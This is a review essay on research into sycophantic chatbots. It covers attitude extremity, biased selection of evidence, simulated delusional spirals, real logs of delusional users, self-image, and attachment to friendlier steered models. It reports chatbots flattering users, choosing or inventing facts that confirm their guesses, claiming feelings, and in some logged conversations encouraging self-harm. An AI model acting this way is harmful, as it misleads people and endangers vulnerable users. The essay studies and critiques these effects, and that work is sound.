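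*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than those of a control group, while a chatbot that challenged people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Approval therefore accounted for about half of the gap between the two chatbots. If the same were true of personal conflicts, the effects that Cheng and colleagues found would be about half as large when measured against a neutral group, though moral disputes may well work differently.

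The sycophantic chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain of their views. These changes were small, but they followed a single short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had expected it to. The 2.68-point increase in extremity therefore applies to a chatbot instructed to validate people, and ordinary chatbots may have a smaller effect on political views.

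The third experiment separated validation from information. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking with the sycophantic one than with the challenging one. When the chatbots gave no facts, Iyer reports no difference in extremity between the two. Selective facts seem to have changed people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So validation on its own may do little to change political beliefs, but it could still influence them by bringing people back to a one-sided source.

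Participants didn't seem to notice that the information was one-sided. They viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. They also rated themselves more favourably after talking with a sycophantic chatbot.

### How much weight approval deserves

Even careful reasoners can put too much weight on approval if they misjudge how easily an adviser gives it. Approval is evidence that someone acted rightly only if the adviser approves of right acts more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

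$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose someone has skipped a friend's wedding and thinks there is a 50% chance this was right. They ask a chatbot that approves of right acts 95% of the time. If they believe it approves of wrong acts only 10% of the time, its approval multiplies the odds that they were right by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which raises their confidence to 90%.

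Suppose the chatbot actually approves of wrong acts 51% of the time, the models' average rate on the Reddit posts in Study 1. Its approval should then multiply the odds that the act was right by only 0.95/0.51 ≈ 1.86, which gives a confidence of 65%. The user is 25 percentage points too confident solely because they misjudged how often the chatbot approves of wrong acts.

Criticism works differently:

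| How often the adviser approves of wrong acts | Warranted confidence after approval | Warranted confidence after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 51% | 65% | 9% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Feedback from an adviser who is as likely to approve of wrong acts as right ones provides no information. But criticism from the adviser in the middle row is still strong evidence that a person is wrong, because that adviser rarely criticises people who are right. A user who knows that a chatbot is sycophantic should therefore give little weight to its approval and take its criticism seriously.

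Asking again adds little evidence, because the replies come from the same model and rely on the same one-sided story. A user who believes the 10% figure and mistakenly treats three approving replies as independent would become 99.9% confident.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The 95% is an assumption, and the 51% comes from a test that allowed only two verdicts.

### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

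Chatbots can also mislead people through a biased selection of facts and examples, even when every item is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's current guess.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. The user thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers" and "even numbers that rise by two". The true rule is "even numbers". Assume for simplicity that one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two.

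The user guesses that the rule is "rise by two", when the real rule is "even numbers". A sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. The user assumes that the chatbot is picking at random from the sets that fit the real rule. A set that rises by two would then be ten times as likely if the guess were right, so the user's confidence in the wrong rule jumps from 50% to 91%. A second example of this kind raises it to 99%. A chatbot that really did pick sets of even numbers at random would have a 90% chance of refuting the guess on the first try.

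Users who guess correctly get useful examples, but this doesn't make up for the harm to the others. Imagine 100 users with the same starting beliefs, half of whom guess each rule:

- The 50 who guess "rise by two" all become 91% confident in it.
- Of the 50 who guess "even numbers", five happen to see a set that rises by two and also become 91% confident in the wrong rule. The other 45 rule it out.

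Average confidence in the wrong rule is therefore 55 × 91% divided by 100, or 50%, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds generally for users who state each guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Individual users become more confident, but on average the group gets no closer to the truth. With random examples, average confidence in the wrong rule would have fallen to about 9%.

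They then tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Every participant saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind the numbers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 gave them a new set of numbers before each of two further guesses. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
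|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had about the same effect as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end.

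The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would be less likely to find the rule if their guesses were confirmed than if they were contradicted, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The comparison between random examples and ordinary GPT-5.1 was exploratory, although the gap was large. About 16% of the people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which could have distorted the averages.

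A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People who used ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no such instructions, did worse, so praise was not necessary for the harm. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that selective facts, not validation, changed political attitudes. However, a five-minute number puzzle is very different from a belief that someone cares about. People may be harder to mislead about such beliefs, or more eager to have them confirmed.

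### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule perfectly and starts with no opinion on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side as often as they believe it.
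2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot supports whatever the user said last, without trying to convince them of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer within 100 rounds.

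Each reported fact multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, up or down. To become 99% confident in the false answer, the user has to hear 12 more facts against the truth than for it. The chance of this is below 1% with an impartial chatbot. The rate was detectably higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. Fully sycophantic replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever answer happened to get ahead early. Half of the users end up on each side, so the average belief stays at 50%, which agrees with the result from Batista and Griffiths.

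Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them. A sycophantic chatbot that can only report true facts can still choose which of two facts to report, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. When the user voices the true opinion, the chatbot reports a fact against it only if both facts point the wrong way, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. At first, the user is equally likely to voice either opinion, so 40% of the reported facts support the false one, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false opinion, most of the facts they hear will support it.

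Warning users also helped in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. These users spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, they spiralled less often because the sycophancy was easier to detect. For these informed users, a sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence.

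The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking, but they can't show how common spirals are, because the simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of information and keeps discussing one question for up to 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to resist sycophancy better than an ideal reasoner, but some people might. Someone who largely ignores what chatbots say will learn less from good ones but will also be harder to mislead.

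The word "delusional" is also misleading. Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. The simulated user would change their mind given enough evidence from an honest source. The model therefore explains how someone could become very confident in a false belief, but not why a person with a delusion holds on to it.

### Delusions in real conversations

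Since 2025, news organisations have reported on people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of what people call "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling". They describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He later suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but continued to spiral.

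*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Some participants came through a survey for people with experience of harm from chatbots, and others through the Human Line Project or journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

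About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was conscious. Moore and colleagues classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but their definition was broad and included summarising what the user had said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. A more informative finding is that the chatbots attributed great importance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot said a user's idea was the kind that becomes worth billions of dollars. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness.

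Some of the chatbots' replies were dangerous. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide. Two of the researchers checked every message that the software flagged as expressing suicidal thoughts, so the count of 69 is more reliable than most of the study's figures.

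Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the messages. It agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time in a sample of 560, but was much less reliable on some labels. Its agreement with people about whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

The study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed, so all 19 participants had experienced delusions, and nobody knows how many users they were drawn from. The percentages describe only the messages in these 19 logs, so they don't show that 21% of ordinary chatbot replies claim consciousness.

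The study also cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because it had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily without becoming delusional. If those people's chatbots were equally sycophantic, sycophancy alone could not explain why only some people develop delusions, though it might still harm people who are already vulnerable. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who is becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot and send it messages that are likely to produce extravagant replies. The researchers had no official diagnoses and often lacked a user's full history with chatbots.

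The same problem affects the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affection may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express it.

Moore and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, and for companies to share anonymised records of both harmful and borderline cases. Ordinary collections of chat logs are a poor substitute because, as *DelusionEval* (2026) points out, they don't capture the long, emotional conversations that vulnerable people have with chatbots.

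## Effects on self-image and self-presentation

Chatbots can also affect what people believe about themselves. In the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, 3.6% of the chatbots' messages included a claim that other people admired the user or soon would. Those conversations are extreme, but chatbots praise people in ordinary conversations too. People also change how they present themselves when they expect an AI to judge them.

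Self-image is what a person believes about themselves, such as that they are clever, shy or good with people. Self-presentation is what they show an audience, for example in a job interview or on a dating profile. People who feel outgoing may act that way, but self-presentation can also change self-image, and psychologists have two main explanations for this. According to self-perception theory, people partly work out what they are like by observing what they do. The other explanation, public commitment, is that people feel bound to a trait once an audience has seen them display it. Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, give the example of tripping on a pavement. Someone who trips when alone may curse the pavement, but someone who trips in front of a crowd may decide that they are clumsy.

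### Identity shift

Gonzales and Hancock called this change in self-image "identity shift". *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as self-transformation that results from deliberately presenting oneself through a medium, such as a blog.

In the 2008 experiment, 76 students answered four questions about their lives while playing the part of an extravert or an introvert. They drew on real experiences that suited the part. Some posted their answers on a public blog, along with their name, hometown and other details. The others typed anonymously into a private document. All of them then rated their true personality on ten scales, which gave a total between 10 (very introverted) and 110 (very extraverted):

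| Where they wrote | Acted introverted | Acted extraverted |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Private document | 80.6 | 71.4 |

On the blog, students who had acted extraverted rated themselves 13 points higher than those who had acted introverted. In the private documents, the difference was reversed and not statistically significant. The students received no feedback, so publishing the answers seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

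Most of the effect came from the students who played introverts. They scored 17 points lower on the blog than in the private document, while those who played extraverts scored only 5 points higher, which could easily be chance.

### Adding feedback

In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2011), Walther, Liang and colleagues asked 212 students to play the same two parts. Half posted their answers to a blog, and half submitted them privately to a computer program. Half of each group then received feedback saying that they came across as the type they had been playing.

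None of the feedback reflected a real judgement. On the blog, a lab assistant posing as a graduate student at another university posted a prepared comment. The program was a fake that waited five seconds and displayed a prepared result. The table shows how much more extraverted the students who played extraverts rated themselves than those who played introverts, on a scale from 1 to 11:

| Setting and source of feedback | Gap without feedback | Gap with feedback |
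|---|---|---|
| Blog, apparent graduate student | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Private, computer program | 0.64 | 1.20 |

Walther and colleagues concluded that feedback strengthens identity shift and that a computer's feedback works at least as well as a person's. The averages fit this conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The main test compared the scores with a pattern predicted from the part played, the setting and the feedback, but a prediction from the part alone fitted about equally well. Feedback widened the gap by 0.7 points on average, but the spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.6, so the true effect could be zero.

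The study also failed to reproduce the 2008 result. Without feedback, the blog produced almost no gap, and the gaps were larger in private than in public. This may be because Walther and colleagues didn't ask the bloggers for their names and hometowns. They had pointed out that the earlier experiment couldn't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of being identifiable. Memory could also explain the private gaps, because a student who has just spent several minutes recalling shy moments may feel shy for a while, no matter who reads about them.

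Two further problems make it hard to apply the result to chatbots. Participants received feedback from an apparent person only on the blog and from the computer only in private, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source. The feedback also confirmed a trait without praising it, and being told that you seem introverted signals approval only if you want to be introverted.

### When an AI does the assessing

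People may change how they present themselves before they get any feedback, based on what they think the audience wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. It found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them, which the paper calls the AI assessment effect.

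In one experiment, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a 7-point scale. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a person to assess them and 5.85 when they expected an AI. So people also adjusted their answers for a human assessor, but less than half as much as for an AI. If an employer had selected everyone who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have been chosen with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

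The effect also appeared when the answers had consequences. In another experiment, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical attributes somewhat higher.

People seem to present themselves as more analytical to AI assessors because they believe AI gives more weight to analysis than to feelings. Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why this belief might be wrong, and those participants then presented themselves about as analytically as people who faced a human assessor. Employers could therefore reduce the effect by correcting the belief, although applicants who learn a system's actual criteria may adjust to those instead.

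These studies measured self-presentation, not self-image. The experiment with 1,138 people offers a clue about self-image, because participants described themselves again at least four days later, some of them to a different kind of assessor. Those who switched from a human to an AI presented themselves as more analytical, and those who switched from an AI to a human presented themselves as less so. If describing themselves to an AI once had changed how people saw themselves, those who switched to a human should have kept more of their analytical style.

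### What people tell a chatbot about themselves

People may feel less need to impress a chatbot that has no power over them. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, cites evidence that some people prefer to tell a chatbot about embarrassing or very personal experiences. This is understandable, since the chatbot won't gossip with their friends or treat them differently afterwards. But this preference doesn't show that people reveal more to a chatbot than to a person, or that they describe themselves more accurately.

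A chatbot's manner can affect what users reveal. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, cites studies in which users disclosed more deeply after a chatbot made emotional disclosures of its own. The effects of style can be limited, though. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment in which two dialogue styles led to some differences in the language of users' disclosures but no difference in most other measures.

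When users describe an experience to a chatbot, its reply can also offer an interpretation of that experience. In an example from *Knowing oneself with and through AI*, a user describes an uncomfortable conversation at work and the chatbot calls them brave. The user might otherwise have remembered the conversation as merely awkward.

People's self-image may shift even when a chatbot says nothing about their character. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 Americans rated themselves on 20 traits before and after talking with GPT-4o for about nine minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and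 averaged its answers.

After personal conversations, the average difference between a participant's ratings and GPT-4o's fell from about 21 to 19 percentage points per trait. The change after impersonal conversations was not significant. In the personal group, participants' ratings also became slightly more like each other's, and 72% of participants said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the traits, so direct praise for those traits can't explain much of the shift.

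Li and colleagues interpret this as people taking on the chatbot's personality, at least briefly. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o probably rated itself high on attractive traits and low on unattractive ones. If a pleasant chat made people feel better about themselves, their self-ratings would have moved closer to GPT-4o's without their copying it.

### Wording suggested by AI

Some people who let an AI write part of their self-presentation, such as a message, a profile or a post, feel uneasy about the result. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI to help them communicate, one participant felt like a poor communicator who sounded good with AI, and asked "is that really me?" Another sometimes felt that their partner was dating the AI. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined AI-written reframings of users' negative thoughts. When the wording only partly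 resembled them, users could find it aspirational but also alienating, like "another self".

Interviews can reveal these reactions, but not how common they are or whether the borrowed wording changes self-image. The two explanations of identity shift lead to different predictions. If people learn what they are like from their own behaviour, a witty profile that an AI wrote should have little effect, because its owner did nothing witty. If public commitment matters more, the profile could still change its owner's self-image, because it appears under their name and other people will expect them to be witty. The students in both identity shift experiments wrote their own answers, so those results don't show which prediction is correct. Researchers could test this by having some people write their own profiles and others post AI-written ones that describe the same traits.

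AI wording may also make people sound more alike. Li and colleagues cite research in which writers who used an AI assistant moved towards its content and style, which made their writing more similar.

### Whether praise inflates self-image

The evidence that agreeable chatbots inflate self-image is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after brief chats with a sycophantic chatbot. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than users of a neutral one did (d = 0.06, p = 0.26). The difference was slightly larger when they compared themselves with people they knew, but still not significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). The trial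 therefore makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one.

The length of exposure could explain the difference if the lift from praise fades over time or as people get used to it. This would contradict *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper which proposes that repeated praise first raises people's confidence in their abilities and then makes them overconfident. The trial found no such build-up in self-ratings, although three weeks may be too short for one to appear.

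The studies also covered different topics. Rathje and colleagues had people discuss politics, where a chatbot that agrees with users can make them feel better informed than their opponents. People in the trial discussed topics such as relationships and habits, and someone who asks for help with a bad habit has already admitted a weakness.

The measured effect also depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with an impartial chatbot given the same instructions on tone. Rathje and colleagues also used a chatbot that challenged people, which might have lowered self-ratings and so made the sycophantic chatbot's effect look larger.

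The most convincing explanation may be what the chatbots praised. Batista and Griffiths modelled their agreeable chatbot on the one from Rathje and colleagues, and its instructions were to make users feel intelligent and correct. The chatbot in the three-week trial was instructed to support users' views. Telling people they are clever is a more direct way to raise their opinion of their intelligence than agreeing that they should change jobs. Still, the two studies differed in all these ways at once, so only an experiment that varies them separately could show which matters.

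Users rarely complain about an inflated self-image. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found that about 0.26% of users raised this concern, while many found the flattery annoying. This figure is a poor measure of how often self-images become inflated, because people who overestimate themselves are unlikely to report it.

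### A shy user who rehearses with a bot

Suppose a shy employee practises before each weekly meeting with a chatbot that tells them their point is clear and worth making. After a few weeks, they start to speak up, colleagues respond well, and they come to see themselves as someone who can contribute.

When people become able to speak up in meetings after using a chatbot, their improved self-image isn't inflated, because it reflects a real ability. The chatbot may have helped by teaching them what to say. One participant in *From Content to Strategy* described learning new ways to communicate from AI and then handling similar situations alone. The chatbot's approval may also have made people willing to try. But once they speak in a meeting, they get responses from a real audience, which could account for much of the change in self-image.

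The identity shift experiments offer less support for this hopeful account than they might seem to. In the 2008 experiment, acting extraverted in public did not reliably make students feel more extraverted. In the 2011 experiment, feedback shifted the self-ratings of students who played introverts by about half a point, and of those who played extraverts by less than 0.2 points. The students already rated themselves as fairly extraverted, so they had less room to move up, and shy people might respond more. Walther and colleagues describe a long-running debate about whether online interaction mainly helps shy people compensate or mainly benefits people who are already outgoing. Neither experiment can settle this debate, because neither measured how extraverted the students were beforehand.

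An employee who rehearsed a rambling or insulting speech with a chatbot that praised everything would learn about the problem only from colleagues' reactions. Researchers could test whether approval helps shy people speak up by randomly assigning them to practise with an approving chatbot, a candid one or none, then counting how often they speak in real meetings.

### Restyling over months

The evidence is most limited on whether people gradually change how they present themselves to please an AI audience. Li and colleagues studied a single conversation, and most of Goergen and colleagues' experiments involved a single self-description. The three-week trial lasted longer but did not test how people present themselves to others.

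Praise that never varies is unlikely to change how people present themselves much. An AI that screens job applications is more likely to, because it accepts some people and rejects others, and applicants may face such systems dozens of times. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants and found that those who suspected more algorithmic involvement also reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was only 0.12. If these adjustments became a habit, they could also affect how applicants talk about themselves elsewhere. Researchers could test this by following job seekers for several months and comparing how they describe themselves to employers, to friends and in private.

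## Attachment to chatbots and the split between liking and wanting

Some people come to feel that a chatbot is a friend or a partner. Researchers often call this a parasocial relationship, meaning a relationship someone feels with a figure who does not know or care about them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the phenomenon in 1956 to explain why audiences felt they knew television performers they had never met. A viewer who answers a presenter's "good evening" is having a parasocial interaction, and one who misses the presenter over the summer has a parasocial relationship.

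### Whether "parasocial" fits a machine that answers

Banks (2026) argues in *Ghosting the Machine* that "parasocial" is the wrong word for chatbots because their replies depend on what the user writes. Horton and Wohl called parasocial interaction "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A television presenter can't hear the viewer, but in a chat each message builds on the last and both parties influence where the conversation goes. Many chatbots also adapt to the user over time. Users often put effort into these relationships too, whereas a television viewer has no obligation to keep watching.

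Banks argues that a relationship with a chatbot can be reciprocal even if the chatbot only simulates give and take, because reciprocity only requires each party's actions to depend on the other's. The parties need not be equals, since parents and small children have real relationships. People don't need proof that the other party has an inner life, since they have real relationships with dogs while guessing at what dogs think and feel. Banks also worries that people use "parasocial" to mean "unreal", which stigmatises users and discourages researchers from studying how these relationships work.

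In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) keep the term. In their view, what matters is that a person gives social standing to something that can't return it, even if it can reply. Borges built an AI agent called Liv and added it to group chats with friends, one of whom was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Unlike a television presenter, Liv could have replied, but if Borges and Gill are right, it could feel neither affection for the baby nor indifference.

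The two sides mostly agree about how chatbots behave, but disagree about whether the structure of the exchange or the absence of a caring partner should decide what we call it. Banks defines reciprocity so broadly that a chess computer would meet the definition. Borges and Gill assume that an agent has no inner life, which Banks considers an open philosophical question. Liu (2025) reviewed the research in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* and urged scholars to keep the concept of parasocial interaction within its original limits, because they tend to misread it as reciprocal when they apply it to interactive machines.

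Findings about television audiences may not apply to chatbots. A presenter is equally warm to every viewer, so viewers can't get more warmth by behaving differently. A chatbot's approval can depend on what the user says, which makes reward learning possible. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) adds that people are more likely to respond socially to an agent that can "talk back".

### Attachment, anthropomorphism and dependence

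Attachment, in the psychological sense, is more specific than fondness. The theory began with infants and the adults who care for them, and psychologists later extended it to adult relationships. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment:

- keeping close to the other party
- distress at separation or loss
- turning to the other party for comfort (a "safe haven")
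- feeling secure enough to explore and act independently because of the relationship (a "secure base")

Attachment does not require the other party to feel anything, so people can be attached to celebrities or even objects. Whether a bond with a chatbot is parasocial is therefore a separate question from whether it is an attachment.

Attachment to a chatbot often comes with anthropomorphism, which is attributing human-like mental states to something that isn't human. But people can feel close to a chatbot without being sure that it feels anything. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 adults who used AI socially into five groups based on their survey answers. The most closely bonded group, 6.5% of the sample, scored 6.7 out of 7 on feeling connected and in tune with the AI, but only 3.9, just below the midpoint, on believing it could have feelings and other experiences.

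That average could come from a mix of believers and sceptics, and it was still the highest of the five groups. Two other groups provide stronger evidence, because both scored about 3.4 on whether the AI could have experiences, but one scored 5.5 on feeling connected and the other 4.3. So belief in the AI's feelings can't be the only thing that makes people feel close to it.

Dependence means struggling to do without something, or continuing to use it despite harm. Someone who talks to a companion character once a week and feels better afterwards may be attached but not dependent. A writer who relies on one model to work may be dependent on it without feeling any affection for it.

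### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but one can be strong when the other is weak. For example, a gambler may feel a strong urge to play a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens with friendly chatbots. If it does, asking users whether they enjoyed a conversation would be a poor measure of how attached they were becoming. A company that tuned its chatbot for high ratings in first conversations might also overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

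### Adjusting a chatbot's friendliness

The usual way to make a chatbot friendlier is to give it written instructions, but in an experiment, a participant can undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

They started with about 16,000 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, claims of feelings or personal experiences, and signs of interest in the user. From these pairs, the researchers learned a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely:

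$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's original activations at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model (the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1) behaved as usual.

When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on written instructions. In a separate test, 297 people confirmed that replies seemed more relationship-seeking at higher steering doses and remained coherent.

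Steering also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of doses. The friendly versions were probably also more flattering, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five doses for four weeks. It also randomised whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomised the dose within each study but not who joined which study, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence.

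### What changed over four weeks

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (doses below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Novelty wearing off explains only about half of this change, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session.

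Engagement and attachment peaked when the dose of friendliness was 0.5, and the full dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a dose of about 0.3. That is more than halfway from the unsteered model to the most appealing dose.

The friendly versions also produced more attachment:

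| What participants rated from 0 to 100 | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Wanting to consult the AI between sessions, or using its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The study's main measure of wanting is sadness at the end of the week, which rose by about 2 points a week overall and slightly faster with the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it could be ordinary sadness about something ending. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also slightly faster with the friendly versions.

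These trends are real but small. The reported rates imply that the gap in sadness between the friendly and cold versions widened by less than 3 points over the month, and that the gap in feeling understood narrowed by about 2 points. At the end of the month, people still felt much better understood by the friendly versions than by the cold ones.

Giving chatbots a memory made no difference to most outcomes, even though participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendlier one thought it remembered more. Memory should have mattered more if a chatbot's ability to develop along with its user were essential to these bonds, as the debate over the term "parasocial" might suggest.

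### Saying goodbye

Because people may overstate their sadness, Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. Their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 for those who left.

On average, though, the friendly versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. People said goodbye most often at the moderately friendly dose of 0.5, but the coldest version also got more goodbyes than expected. Saying goodbye may have meant different things in these two cases. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 16% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

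The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. Politeness or curiosity may therefore explain much of the goodbye rate. Growing attachment could explain the increase, but so could differences between people who sign up for a month of conversations and people who sign up for a single session.

### Who wanted more while liking less

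Averages can hide different kinds of people, so the researchers also looked at whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking and wanting moved together. Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% who liked the chatbot less but were sadder to stop as showing signals of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was one in 11, or about 9 points, between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

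"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a participant who got slightly bored and felt sad in the final week would count. The classification doesn't show that anyone struggled to stop or neglected other parts of their life.

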